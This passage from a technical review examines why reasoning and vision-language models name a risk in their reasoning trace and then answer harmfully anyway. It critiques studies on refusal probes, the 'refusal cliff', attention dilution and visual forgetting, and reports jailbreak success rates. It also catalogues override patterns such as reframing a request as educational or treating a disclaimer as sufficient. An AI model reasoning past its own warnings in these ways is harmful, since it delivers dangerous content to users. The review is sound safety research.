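This is good evidence that the prompt accounts for much of the outcome, but it doesn't show that the trace has no effect. The hidden state at the first token depends only on the prompt and that token, so if two runs on the same prompt both start with "Okay", their hidden states at that token are identical. The probe must then give both runs the same score, even if one ends in a refusal and the other in a harmful answer. Its success comes mostly from differences between prompts. On the prompts that Yamaguchi and colleagues selected, where different traces led to opposite outcomes,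 the probe would have little information for telling the outcomes apart.

### How often later text changes the outcome

Ri and colleagues also cut traces short. They generated eight traces per prompt, kept the first 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or all of each, and sampled eight answers from every cut. They measured how much the answers varied using continuation variance, the average of 4q(1 − q), where q is the share of the eight answers that are refusals. It is zero when all eight agree, and would average 0.875 if each answer were equally likely to be a refusal or not. In every model it was below 0.2 with only 20% of the trace kept, and it fell further at later cuts. They conclude that the rest of a trace mostly continues in the direction set by its opening.

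This measure can miss overrides. Suppose a model would refuse 96% of the time after a fifth of its trace and 4% of the time at the end. The continuation variance is 0.15 at both points, although the outcome has reversed. Whether such a reversal could go unnoticed depends on how the researchers continued the traces. The paper describes sampling final responses from the shortened trace, which suggests that the model answered at once. If so, the low variance at 20% shows that the model answers consistently when made to answer at that point, but the remaining 80% of the trace could still change the outcome.

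Another of their experiments is more directly relevant to warnings. For each of the four reasoning models, three other language models labelled every sentence in about 2,000 traces as leaning towards refusal, leaning towards compliance or neutral. Sentences that raised safety concerns counted as leaning towards refusal. Between 15% and 34% of traces, depending on the model, switched from one leaning to the other at least once. For each switch, the researchers cut the trace just before and just after it, and generated 100 answers from each version.

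Most switches, 71% to 92%, had no statistically significant effect on the answers. About three quarters happened when at least 95% of the answers already went the same way. When a switch did have a significant effect, it usually moved the answers in the direction of the text. An override normally contains a switch from a warning to a plan for helping, so if overrides follow the general pattern, many lost warnings had little effect on the answers to begin with. But the paper doesn't report overrides separately, and they could easily be an exception.

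Ri and colleagues also compared answers with and without thinking, and found that between 70% and 97% of prompts kept the same majority outcome. Where thinking changed the outcome, Qwen3-8B, Olmo-3-7B-Think and Phi-4-Reasoning tended to become more compliant, while GPT-OSS-20B tended to refuse more. When the researchers varied the length of the trace, the same three models generally became more compliant as they thought for longer, up to the point where they would have stopped on their own. This result is the best support here for gradual loss, but it is in tension with the claim that little happens after the opening. They could both be true if most prompts are settled early and a minority drift towards compliance.

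The hidden states are weaker evidence for gradual loss than they first appear. The researchers measured the distance between the average hidden states of eventual refusals and eventual compliant answers, relative to the spread within each group. This separation was large at the first token, shrank through the middle of the trace and grew again at the end, in all four main models and five others. But the middle of a trace deals with the subject of the request, and subjects vary widely. That variation would increase the spread within each group and shrink the measure even if the model's tendency to refuse stayed the same.

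### A weaker refusal signal at the first token

If the start matters so much, reasoning training may have damaged refusal there. In *First Token Matters*, Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026) compared three R1-distilled models (7, 8 and 14 billion parameters) with ordinary chat models from the same families. Attention heads carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. The researchers identified heads involved in safety in each chat model, used them to derive a refusal direction for each layer, and measured how strongly each hidden state pointed along that direction.

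While the models read a harmful text prompt, the reasoning models partly tracked the chat models. At the first generated token, the reasoning models' refusal signal dropped sharply, which the researchers call onset refusal collapse. To put a number on it, let G be the chat model's signal minus the reasoning model's, measured at the last prompt token (G₋₁) and the first generated token (G₀):

onset collapse = (G₀ − G₋₁) ÷ average size of the two models' signals at those two tokens

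Across 100 harmful prompts per pair, the average was 189% for the 8B model, 100% for the 14B model and 20% for the 7B model. All three confidence intervals exclude zero, but the effect is much smaller in the 7B model. The 7B pair is also a poorer match, because that model was derived from a mathematics model but compared with a general chat model.

A larger problem with the comparison is that the first generated token starts the chat model's answer but the reasoning model's trace. The chat model's answer to a harmful request is usually a refusal, so some of the gap may reflect the difference between an apology and a word like "Okay". The R1 models began the vast majority of their traces with such words even when they refused later, so a weak signal at this point can't determine the outcome by itself.

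The start of the reasoning trace affects the outcome. When the researchers forced the trace to begin with a single safety-related word, the attack success rate (ASR) on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful text requests, fell from 49.20% to 20.13% in the 7B model and from 37.38% to 4.47% in the 8B model. Adding the refusal direction to the hidden state at the first token, without changing the words, lowered the ASR to 15.02% in the 7B model and 7.35% in the 8B model. Longer safety phrases were not consistently better than one word.

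These interventions show that the outcome is easy to change at the start, but not that it is hard to change later, as it would be if it were settled by then. To test that, researchers would have to make the same intervention at several points in the trace and compare the effects.

### The refusal cliff

Yin, Leong and colleagues (2025), in *Refusal Falls Off a Cliff*, describe the opposite pattern, in which the signal survives the trace and disappears at the end. They trained a refusal probe to separate refusals of harmful requests from ordinary answers to ordinary requests:

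P(refusal | h) = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is a hidden state from the last layer, w and b are the values that training adjusts, and σ converts the result to a probability. The researchers trained the probe on the hidden state at the final token of each of 256 examples, and its accuracy on held-out examples averaged more than 95%. They then applied it at every token from the start of a harmful text prompt to the end of the trace and called the resulting probability the refusal score.

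In reasoning models that did poorly on safety tests, the score rose gradually and levelled off about as high as in safer models of the same family. It then fell abruptly at the last few tokens, which close the trace and are nearly the same every time. The researchers examined this drop, called the refusal cliff, layer by layer in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B and found that it was larger in the deeper layers. Phi-4-Reasoning and Qwen3-Thinking, which are safer, showed little or no cliff, and in such models the score sometimes rose at the end.

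In two experiments, the researchers intervened on the model. In the first, they cut the trace short and made the model answer at once. The cliff shrank and refusals became more common, so the drop depends on what the model has written and not only on the closing tokens. In the second, they looked for attention heads that lowered the refusal score at the cliff, and found a small number with a strong effect. When they switched off about 3% of the heads, the ASR fell below 10%, compared with 19% to 38% for the two R1 models on the same test sets without any intervention.

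The head experiment makes it likely that something at the end of the trace suppresses refusal in these models. A test on harmless requests would make this evidence more convincing, because a model that refused harmless and harmful requests more often would also have a lower ASR. Yin and colleagues warn that one head can serve several tasks and that other parts of a model can compensate for a missing head.

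The plateau may not represent an intention to refuse. The refusals in the probe's training data came from AdvBench, a collection of harmful requests, and the ordinary answers came from a general chat dataset. A probe could therefore reach 95% by detecting harmful topics rather than refusal. A high score in the middle of a trace might then mean only that the model is still representing the subject as harmful. A better training set would include both refused and answered harmful requests.

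### Recognition after the harmful text

None of these experiments used images. *SafetyReminder* (Tang, Xin and colleagues, AAAI 2026) did, with LLaVA-1.5-7B and Qwen2-VL-7B. Neither model writes a separate reasoning trace, so the paper's results concern positions within the answer.

Their examples show a model giving harmful instructions and then adding that the activity is illegal and dangerous, which they call delayed safety awareness. In responses to harmful inputs, safety-related words clustered at the beginning and end and were largely missing from the middle. Under a jailbreak, more of them fell near the end. The researchers conclude that the models' awareness of harm is suppressed during generation and revives too late.

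A more ordinary explanation for the pattern is that refusals open with an apology, which puts safety words at the beginning, and harmful answers often close with a disclaimer, which puts them at the end. A mixture of the two would produce both clusters even if no single response started out aware of the danger, lost that awareness and regained it. A disclaimer may also be a stylistic habit learned in training rather than a sign that the model has just recognised the danger.

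Delayed safety awareness differs from an override, which starts with a warning. As in the text-only results, though, a model can detect harm without refusing. While developing their defence, Tang and colleagues trained a model's hidden states to register harm and found that the model could still fail to refuse. The classifier that measured this awareness was trained only on text prompts, so it may miss some of what a model registers from an image.

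The closest experiment to resampling with images is by Ghosal and colleagues, who tested R1-Onevision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1 on HADES. They stopped each model partway through a trace, sampled up to 20 candidates for the next reasoning step and kept the one that a safety reward model scored as safest. Even the best of 20 stayed below their safety threshold. Safe continuations were already rare by that point, which is consistent with the outcome being settled early. They also found that steering the first one to three steps was usually enough to prevent harm. But they sampled single steps rather than final answers, and a model that writes an unsafe step can still refuse later.

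### One model, several answers

Comparing the models resolves some of the disagreement. Ri and colleagues found that the outcome could be predicted early in Qwen3-8B and Phi-4-Reasoning, which come from families where Yin and colleagues found little or no cliff. The outcome may be settled early in these models, while weaker ones drop late.

That can't be the whole explanation, because results differ even within one model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Yamaguchi and colleagues found outcomes settled within a few sentences, Yang and colleagues found a collapse at the first token, and Yin and colleagues found a refusal score that stayed high until the end.

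The outcome can be settled early even if the internal signal drops late, provided the opening sentence determines whether the trace will end in a cliff. Resampling would then show the outcome fixed early, while a probe would show the signal falling late. The collapse reported by Yang and colleagues is harder to reconcile with the plateau reported by Yin and colleagues. When Yang and colleagues prevented the collapse, the refusal signal was much stronger through the rest of the trace, so it must have been fairly weak there without the intervention. Yin and colleagues, however, used a probe and found the signal about as strong as in safer models.

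The two instruments probably measure different things. Yamaguchi and colleagues cite earlier work showing that language models can represent harmfulness and refusal separately. If Yin and colleagues' probe reads mainly harmfulness and Yang and colleagues' direction reads mainly refusal, both results can be correct, with the model representing the harm throughout but never being strongly inclined to refuse. That would describe many overrides well, but nobody has tested it on traces with a written warning. The text of the trace matters too, since *Beyond a Single Direction* (Yang, Meier and colleagues, 2026) found that it helps sustain a refusal in this same model.

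### A resampling test with images

A researcher could test the accounts on a multimodal reasoning model as follows:

1. Collect inputs in which the text looks harmless and the image carries the danger. Run the model 50 times on each, and keep the inputs it refuses between 30% and 70% of the time.
2. From those runs, select about 40 overrides, with a warning in the first fifth of the trace and a harmful answer.
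3. Cut each trace at 0%, 20%, 50%, 80% and 100% of its length. Keep the image and request in place, let the model write the rest 50 times from each cut, and record the share of refusals. At 100%, only the answer is new.
4. Record a refusal probe's score just before and just after the tokens that close the trace. Train the probe on dangerous image inputs that the model refused and dangerous image inputs that it answered, so that it can't succeed by recognising a harmful topic.

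The table shows the refusal rates, in per cent, that each account would predict. The numbers are invented.

| Account | 0% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Settled at the start | 50 | 8 | 5 | 4 | 2 |
| Gradual loss | 50 | 56 | 35 | 14 | 2 |
| Late drop | 50 | 58 | 57 | 55 | 2 |

The selection of inputs and traces fixes the first and last columns, so only the middle three are informative. The model has written its warning by the 20% cut. A refusal rate of 8% at that cut would mean the warning had almost no effect, while a rate above 50% would mean it had some effect that later text removed. In the late-drop row, the final fifth of the trace changes the outcome, and the probe can show whether the internal signal falls during that text or at the closing tokens.

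The researcher should also run the same cuts on traces that came from the same inputs, contained a warning and ended in a refusal. Averaged over all runs of an input, the expected refusal rate is the same at every cut, because the rate at each cut is the average over all possible continuations from that point. The rates in the table fall because the test keeps only runs that ended badly. They should rise in runs that ended in a refusal, and comparing the two groups shows where their rates diverge.

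This design misses any loss that happens in nearly every run. If a model almost always writes a warning and then drops its refusal at the closing tokens, the regenerated runs will do the same. The refusal rate will then be low at every cut, including the one at 0%, so the input would not pass the first step. For such inputs, the researcher can stop the trace at each cut and make the model answer immediately. Refusals that become rarer with each later cut would point to gradual loss. A probe score that stays high until the closing tokens would point to a late drop, and low refusal rates with a low probe score throughout would mean that the outcome was settled at the start.

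Averaging across traces can also make a sudden drop look gradual. If each of the 40 traces fell from 55% to 5% at a single sentence, but at different points in the reasoning, the average curve would slope down smoothly. A fall that large would be visible in a single trace, because with 50 completions per cut, the standard error of a rate near 50% is about 7 percentage points. The researcher can then add cuts between the two on either side of the fall to find the sentence responsible.

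## Whether the image and the early text lose weight as reasoning grows

If a warning loses its effect gradually, the model may be relying less and less on what came early in the sequence, either the image, which is the evidence for the danger, or the words of the warning. Researchers usually study both through the model's attention to earlier tokens. Visual forgetting is the decline in a model's reliance on the image as its reasoning trace grows. The main experiments on it measure accuracy or hallucination, but the closest experiment that measures refusals uses only text.

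### Measuring the image's share of attention

At each step, an attention head gives every earlier token a score sᵢ for its relevance to the current position, then converts the scores into weights:

αᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

Each head's attention weights add up to 1, so one token can gain weight only if others lose it. The head combines information from the earlier tokens in proportion to their weights. The image's share at a given step is the total weight on all the image tokens, averaged over the heads. For example, if there are two heads and one puts 30% of its weight on the image while the other puts 10%, the share is 20%.

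*Remember-R1* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses the attention heads of the last layer and measures visual forgetting as the average share of attention on the image early in the output minus the average share late in it. *More Thought, Less Accuracy?* (Tian, Zou and colleagues, 2025) averages over all layers, so the two papers' shares aren't comparable. Dong and colleagues also use attention to explain Safety Context Amnesia, but they examine it across a model's layers instead of along its reasoning trace.

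The image's share of attention can fall simply because the model has written more tokens. Suppose the image gets 30% of the weight and the 50 prompt tokens get the other 70%. The model then writes 250 tokens, each with as much weight as a prompt token. The image's share drops to 30 ÷ (30 + 70 + 350), or about 7%, although the score of every image token hasn't changed.

### Taking the image away

A more direct test is to delete the image partway through the reasoning and see whether the answer gets worse. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2025) did this with QVQ-72B-Preview, a reasoning model from Alibaba, in *Mitigating Visual Forgetting via Take-along Visual Conditioning for Multi-modal Long CoT Reasoning*. They used MathVista, a set of mathematical questions about images, and first dropped the 30.9% of questions that the model could answer from the text alone. They then divided each reasoning trace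 into eight parts, kept the first few, removed the image and let the model finish.

Accuracy was 43.1% when the image was present throughout and 40.9% when it was removed halfway, a drop of only 2.2 points. Removing it near the start lowered accuracy by about 20 points. Some of that larger drop comes from the choice of questions, since the researchers had already excluded those that didn't need the image.

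Sun and colleagues conclude that the model relies too heavily on its own text in the second half of the trace. But the result would be the same if the model had already written down the relevant information from the image. Once the trace contains the lengths and angles from a diagram, for example, the model can finish the calculation without the diagram. A small loss of accuracy therefore shows that the model no longer needs the image for most of these questions, which isn't necessarily a fault.

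The researchers also looked at attention directly and found that the image's share declined as the trace grew. In the handful of cases they plotted for one layer, the image had largely faded from the attention map after about 20% of the tokens. Even then, information from the image can reach later tokens indirectly. When the model writes that an angle is 40 degrees, the vectors it computes for those words contain information from the image, and later tokens can attend to the words instead.

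### When more reasoning makes the answer worse

Tian and colleagues left the image in place, cut the reasoning off at various points and made the model answer immediately. They tested R1-OneVision, VLAA-Thinker and Vision-R1, the same three models that Ghosal and colleagues later tested for safety on HADES. As the reasoning got longer, accuracy rose at first, then levelled off and in some cases fell. On MMStar and HallusionBench, two test sets that depend heavily on reading the picture correctly, accuracy ended more than 2% below its peak, which cancelled most of the benefit of reasoning.

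GPT-5 attributed 55.23% of Vision-R1's errors to misreading the image and 33.05% to faulty logic. The paper reports that stopping early could have prevented many of the misreadings, but it counts an error as recoverable if the model gave the right answer at any earlier point, which allows many chances for a correct guess. With one fixed stopping point, the recoverable share was between 4.5% and 8.8%. So the model does sometimes have the right answer and lose it, as in an override, but less often than the looser criterion would suggest.

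The paper's best evidence for forgetting is in an appendix. The researchers interrupted reasoning traces from Qwen2.5-VL-7B with short true or false statements about the picture and asked the model to judge them. Its accuracy fell as the trace went on, to around 50%, which is chance, although the image was still in the input. This test measures what the model can report about the picture, so it doesn't depend on interpreting attention. However, an interruption mid-calculation is an unusual input, and some of the drop may come from the model handling it badly.

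Longer reasoning can also improve performance. In *More Thinking, Less Seeing?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared eight reasoning models with the Qwen2.5-VL models they came from and found more hallucination in all eight. But when they varied the length of the reasoning traces, performance typically rose and then fell as the traces got longer. The best length depended on the task, and was longer for mathematical questions than for questions about what a picture shows. On both kinds of question, an empty trace was worse than a normal one.

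Most of this research also involves short traces. In Tian and colleagues' tests, R1-OneVision averaged 265 tokens and Vision-R1 averaged 291, so their results provide little evidence about a warning thousands of tokens back.

### Showing the image again

If a model's attention to the image fades as its reasoning grows, one remedy is to redirect it there. Tian and colleagues tried two ways to do this without training. In visual replay, they inserted a smaller copy of the image at four points in the trace. With look-back prompts, they inserted a first-person reminder to check the image at similar points. Attention to the image jumped after both, and replay raised accuracy more than the prompts did.

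Take-along Visual Conditioning, from Sun and colleagues, combines training with replay. The researchers fine-tuned a model on long reasoning examples in which the image reappears halfway, after a sentence that announces it. When the trained model answers a question, the software adds the image tokens again partway through the trace, compressed so that they don't crowd out the reasoning text.

Two newer methods leave the image where it is and use reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Tian and colleagues based a reward on their true or false statements, so the model scores higher if it can still judge the picture late in the trace. The reward applies only when the final answer is correct, which stops the model from earning it with a very short trace.

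Remember-R1, from August 2026, adds three rewards to the usual one for a correct answer. They favour traces that mention what is visible in the image, keep attention on the image until the end, and concentrate it on the regions that matter for the question. Chen and colleagues report that this training raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B from 51.9% to 65.5% on MathVista and the 7-billion-parameter version from 62.3% to 69.8%. Reinforcement learning for correct answers alone took the smaller model to 60.2%, so 8.3 points of its 13.6-point gain can be achieved without the image rewards.

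The table compares each remedy with the closest version of the same model without it. The figures are average accuracy in per cent. The test sets differ, so only the gap within each row is meaningful.

| Remedy | Model | Test sets | Without | With |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look-back prompts | VLAA-Thinker-7B | ten | 51.7 | 52.3 |
| Visual replay | VLAA-Thinker-7B | ten | 51.7 | 53.2 |
| Take-along Visual Conditioning | Qwen2-VL-7B | three | 38.3 | 43.2 |
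| Reward for judging the picture | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | ten | 51.5 | 55.9 |
| Remember-R1 | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | seven | 54.8 | 57.6 |

The gains are real but modest, and Tian and colleagues go too far in calling visual forgetting the fundamental cause of the lost accuracy. They didn't compare replay with inserting an unrelated picture, so part of the benefit could come from interrupting the reasoning.

Increasing attention to the image may not be the right goal, because a model can put weight on image tokens without using what they contain. When Tian and colleagues rewarded a model directly for attention to the image, its average accuracy on six test sets rose from 51.6% to 51.8%. With the reward for judging the image, it reached 56.0%.

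Remember-R1 uses a reward equal to 1 plus the share of attention on the image late in the trace minus the share early in the trace. A model can therefore raise its reward by attending less to the image at the start. Without this reward, the 3-billion-parameter model's average over the seven test sets was 56.5% instead of 57.6%. With all the rewards in place, attention to the image still declined during the trace, but more slowly.

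### How a long trace dilutes a warning

The same arithmetic applies to words. Suppose the trace contains one warning token with a score of 5, and every other token has a score of 0. Since exp(5) is about 148 and exp(0) is 1, the warning's weight is:

- against 500 other tokens: 148 ÷ (148 + 500), or about 23%
- against 5,000 other tokens: 148 ÷ (148 + 5,000), or about 3%

The warning has lost most of its weight even though its score has not changed. Wu, Xiong and colleagues (2026) call this attention dilution in *Does Deeper Reasoning Compromise Alignment?* and propose that it is why long reasoning makes text-only models less safe.

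A higher score or repetition can easily offset dilution, though. With ten times as many competing tokens, the warning keeps 23% of the weight if its score rises from 5 to 7.3, an increase equal to the natural logarithm of 10. A head with a score of 10 for the warning would still give it 81% of the weight against 5,000 competitors. If the trace instead restates the warning once every 500 tokens, the ten copies together keep the 23%.

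Whether dilution matters thus depends on the scores a trained model assigns, which the formula alone doesn't determine. It also depends on what the other tokens contain. Five thousand more tokens about the danger would dilute the first warning but still support a refusal.

### Whether distance weakens a warning further

Wu and colleagues give a second reason for early text to fade, based on rotary position encoding. Models such as Qwen3 and DeepSeek use this method to represent word order. It splits the vectors that determine the scores into pairs of numbers and rotates each pair by an angle that grows with the token's position. The score between two tokens that are τ positions apart then takes this form:

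score(τ) = Σⱼ cⱼ cos(θⱼτ + φⱼ)

Here θⱼ is the rotation speed of pair j, and cⱼ and φⱼ depend on what the two tokens contain. Wu and colleagues argue that the fast pairs oscillate and tend to cancel out at long distances, so the expected score falls. An early instruction would then lose weight both because its own score drops and because more tokens compete with it. They conclude that the weight of any early token tends to zero as the trace gets longer, which they call structurally inevitable.

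The limit is right, but it holds for any model whose scores stay within fixed bounds, with or without rotary encoding. It doesn't determine how much weight is left after 2,000 tokens. The derivation also treats every token of the trace as if it were close to the current position. In a long trace most of them are far away, so if distance weakened the warning, it would weaken much of the competing text as well.

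The slow pairs are also a problem for the argument. A pair that starts out aligned and rotates by 0.0001 radians per token will have turned by half a radian after 5,000 tokens. Since cos(0.5) is about 0.88, it will have lost only 12% of its contribution. A model that relied on such pairs could find a warning from 5,000 tokens back almost as easily as a recent one.

In *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (2024), researchers at Google DeepMind examined Gemma 7B, a text model. It used the fastest-rotating pairs of dimensions to build attention patterns based on position, but overall it relied much more on the slowest pairs, which the researchers suspect carry meaning. They argue that decay with distance is unlikely to be the main reason rotary encoding is useful. Rotary encoding doesn't force early text to lose weight, but another model could still have learned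 to favour recent text, and the study didn't test safety warnings or long reasoning traces.

### Refusals under longer reasoning

Wu and colleagues measured safety with 520 harmful text requests from AdvBench. Every model refused more than 99% of the plain requests, with or without reasoning. Refusal rates fell when the researchers reworded the requests with existing jailbreak methods. Qwen3-8B allows a fair comparison because its reasoning can be switched on or off. Under three of these methods, its refusal rate dropped from 92.31% without reasoning to 57.42% with it, from 85.57% to 73.07%, and from 46.35% to 40.00%.

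The losses are large, but it isn't clear that dilution caused them. In a second experiment, an added prompt made models reason at greater length. Under one jailbreak, Llama2-7B's average output grew from 292 to 436 tokens, and its refusal rate fell from 80.19% to 36.54%. In the toy calculation, an increase of that size would reduce the weight of a token with a score of 5 from about 34% to 25%. Such a small change seems unlikely to cut refusals by more than half. The added prompt probably had some other effect, such as steering the model towards solving the task.

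Output length also depends partly on whether the model refuses, because refusals are usually short and harmful answers are usually long. Under one jailbreak, Qwen3-8B's refusal rate fell from 92.31% to 29.03% while its average output grew from 623 to 1,568 tokens, and the drop in refusals would by itself make the average output longer. The near-perfect results on plain requests are weak evidence against dilution because those outputs were short. Qwen3-8B averaged only 282 tokens on them, even with the added prompt.

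Their remedy, Reasoning Residual Alignment, repeats the user's whole input between the reasoning trace and the answer. They compared it with a fixed reminder to check whether the answer is safe, and with a brief summary of the request followed by a similar reminder. The table gives Qwen3-8B's average refusal rate over the three jailbreak methods.

| Condition | Refusal rate (%) |
|---|---|
| No reasoning | 74.7 |
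| Reasoning | 56.8 |
| Reasoning, then the input again | 61.8 |
| Reasoning, then a summary and safety instruction | 60.8 |
| Reasoning, then a fixed safety reminder | 63.6 |

Repeating the input recovered a little over a quarter of the lost refusals. This is consistent with dilution being part of the cause, but most of the loss remained. The fixed reminder did better without restoring any of the early text, presumably because it is an instruction to refuse harmful requests. It may also make the model refuse harmless requests that sound dangerous, which Wu and colleagues didn't test.

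A mathematics test somewhat supports the idea that repeating the input does more than prompt caution. On competition questions with distracting text added, repeating the input raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 25.00% to 28.33%, while the safety reminder lowered it slightly. But the competition has only 30 questions, so the gain amounts to one more correct answer per run.

### A warning that is already in words

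Evidence that visual forgetting leads to lost warnings is still missing. The four studies by Sun, Tian, Chen, Liu and their colleagues measured accuracy or hallucination. None gave a model a harmful request, showed it the image again partway through the trace and checked whether the answer became safer. The experiment by Wu and colleagues comes closest, but it repeats text to models that were given no image.

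There is also no strong reason to expect the result to carry over. In an override, the model has already written in its trace that the image shows a danger. If it later forgets the image, it still has that statement. Visual forgetting shifts weight from the image to the text the model has written, which includes the warning, so the warning could even gain weight.

The user's request may also gain weight. In their hallucination study, Liu and colleagues found that reasoning models put less attention on the image and more on the instruction than their base models do. In one example with a lengthened trace, attention shifted further in that direction. If this happens when a harmless-sounding question accompanies a dangerous picture, the model would give more weight to the question. It would also mean that early text doesn't always lose weight, contrary to a simple dilution account. Nobody has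 tested whether this shift leads to overrides.

Forgetting the image could still matter when the warning is vague. If the trace describes the scene only as sensitive, and later text treats it as a film set, the model may need the image to detect the mistake. That mistake is less likely if the trace has already described a loaded gun pointed at someone.

A researcher could separate these possibilities by taking overrides from a multimodal reasoning model and cutting each trace just after the warning. The model would then finish each trace many times under five conditions: unchanged, with the image deleted, with the image shown again later, with the warning repeated later, and with unrelated text of the same length in place of the repeated warning. If deleting the image didn't change the refusal rate, loss of the image couldn't explain the overrides. If repeating the warning raised the rate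 and unrelated text didn't, dilution of the warning would be a better explanation. Testing the same insertions on harmless requests would show whether the model had become safer or was just refusing more often.

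## How a model reasons past a risk it has named

A warning can also lose its effect because of what the model writes next, no matter how much attention the model still gives the warning. For example, the model may go on to describe the request as a school project. Researchers have described this pattern separately in models that read images and in models that read only text. The text-only studies have much better counts of it.

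### The premises of Safety Context Amnesia

Safety Context Amnesia, the diagnosis that Dong and colleagues illustrated with the protest example, rests on three premises:

- The model perceives the risk in the image.
- A harmless-looking request invites a harmless reading of the scene.
- Once the trace has adopted that reading, the model keeps later steps consistent with it. The risk becomes background to the task and stops being a reason to refuse.

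If all three hold, better vision won't help, and a model that writes a long trace has more chances to go wrong than one that answers directly.

The premise about wording has the best support, much of it from Xiao and colleagues, who built pairs of inputs with the same dangerous image and underlying intent but worded the request openly in one version and harmlessly in the other. Inside both Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct and Gemma-3-12B-IT, the two versions were close in general meaning but far apart on an axis that tracks the tendency to refuse. So harmless wording weakens refusal even when the picture and the purpose stay the same. Neither model writes a separate reasoning trace, so this effect doesn't depend on one. The harmless reading may already be in place when a reasoning model starts its first sentence.

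For the other two premises, Dong and colleagues rely on example traces and on an analysis of attention.

### Attention from layer to layer

Dong and colleagues measured how much attention different layers of a model give to the dangerous part of an image. In LLaVA-CoT, on scenarios from VLSBench, the early layers attended to the danger whether the request was openly harmful or looked harmless. In the deep layers, attention to it fell sharply when the request looked harmless. Attention maps from Qwen3-VL-Thinking show a similar change for a picture with a gun. The model attends to the gun at layer 10, but by layer 21 its attention has spread out or moved to harmless parts of the scene.

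The table gives the normalised attention scores for the dangerous regions.

| Model | Layer 0 | Layer 4 | Layer 10 | Layer 21 | Layer 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-CoT | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-VL-Thinking | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.45 | 0.26 | 0.15 |

One model, LLaVA-CoT, learned to reason by imitating example traces, and the other, Qwen3-VL-Thinking, learned through reinforcement learning. Dong and colleagues infer that the failure doesn't depend on the training method. They also write that attention to the danger declines "as reasoning deepens", which makes the result sound like evidence that the warning fades as the trace goes on.

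The drop from 0.45 to 0.26 between layers 10 and 21 does not show fading over time, because layers are stages in the computation of a single token. The model runs through both layers for the fifth token of a trace and again for the eight-hundredth. The same drop could occur in the tokens that spell out the warning. To show fading over time, researchers would have to hold the layer fixed and compare tokens before the warning with tokens after it. Studies of visual forgetting do compare early and late tokens, but on questions unrelated to safety.

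The drop is also hard to interpret as suppression. Attention copies information from the image into the vector of the current token, so a deep layer may attend less to the gun because earlier layers have already collected what the model needs. The comparison with openly harmful requests, where attention stayed on the danger, was meant to address this, but the two requests concern different things. The rioters are relevant to a question about inciting the crowd, while the written message is relevant to one about catchy phrases, so any competent model would attend to different parts of the picture. A better control would be a harmless question about the rioters, such as how many there are. If deep-layer attention stayed on them and the model answered normally, attention to the danger would have little to do with refusal.

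Attention in the early layers doesn't show that the model perceives a risk either. A gun is conspicuous, and a model can attend to it without representing it as dangerous. The written trace is better evidence that the model recognized the risk, but Dong and colleagues don't report how often the traces in their test sets named it.

### Paired models with and without reasoning

If the reasoning trace causes a model to disregard the danger, reasoning versions should do worse than their base models on VLSBench, where only the image conveys the danger. Without any defence, Qwen3-VL-Thinking's defence success rate (DSR) was 26 percentage points below Qwen3-VL-Instruct's, which fits this prediction very well. LLaVA-CoT doesn't fit it, because it gave about five more safe responses than its base model, LLaMA-3.2-V, on 1,200 test inputs.

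LLaVA-CoT is also the model in which Dong and colleagues first measured the attention shift. Its base model, which lacks the reasoning training, fails just as often, so the failures don't seem to require that training. Adding a reasoning trace might still have changed the type of failure, from missing the danger to naming it and continuing anyway, but DSR can't detect that change.

Even the comparison between the two Qwen models is uncertain, because GPT-4o, the judge, sometimes marks long refusals as failures, which may have lowered Qwen3-VL-Thinking's score. If 37% of the Thinking responses that GPT-4o marked as failures were refusals, and it made no such mistakes on the Instruct version, the two models would be equally safe. Dong and colleagues checked the judge's errors only while their defence, Intent-Guided Safety Reasoning, was in use. The error rate without the defence is probably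 lower, since the model refuses less often, but nobody has measured it.

Newer models still fail on these inputs. GPT-5.2 reached a DSR of 65.66% on VLSBench without a defence, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 54.33% and Gemini 3 Pro reached 43.66%. The failures include both cases where a model recognised the danger but overrode its own warning and cases where it missed the danger, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the problem Safety Context Amnesia explains.

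### Kinds of override in text models

Text-only studies have gone further, because the researchers looked for the warning in each trace. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Outthink Their Safety*, gave reasoning models 2,000 harmful prompts from WildJailbreak, a collection that includes many disguised requests. They divided each trace into three stages:

1. Risk awareness, in which the model identifies a possible harm.
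2. Risk analysis, in which it considers what the user wants and how serious the harm is.
3. Response strategy, in which it decides how to reply.

Llama-Guard judged whether the final answer was harmful, and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct judged whether the risk-awareness stage explicitly named a risk. The researchers call a harmful answer after a named risk a Self-Jailbreak, another term for an override. They classify a harmful answer without a named risk as Harm Misidentification.

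Self-Jailbreak accounted for nearly 80% of the unsafe cases analysed, and for 93.7% in DeepSeek-R1. These are shares of harmful answers, so they aren't comparable with the risk-visual neglect rate (RVNR), which is a share of recognised risks. They also depend heavily on how often a model mentions risks. If DeepSeek-R1 named a risk in 94% of all its traces, safe and unsafe, then about 94% of its harmful answers would follow a named risk even if the warnings had no connection with the outcome. The 93.7% figure therefore shows that missed danger is a minor problem for DeepSeek-R1 on these prompts, but not that the model usually ignores its warnings.

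After reading traces by hand, the researchers distinguished three kinds of override:

- In benign reframing, the model reinterprets a malicious request as harmless, for example as educational or theoretical.
- In a warning override, the model assumes that a disclaimer is enough to deal with the harm, and answers with one attached.
- In a logical fallacy, the model gets tangled in complicated or contradictory conditions in the prompt and wrongly deduces that it should answer.

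The table gives the share of each kind among a model's overrides, in per cent.

| Model | Warning | Benign reframing | Logical fallacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.9 | 36.9 | 5.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.2 | 38.6 | 3.2 |
| Qwen3-32B | 59.0 | 36.9 | 4.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 57.0 | 40.9 | 2.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 58.5 | 39.2 | 2.3 |

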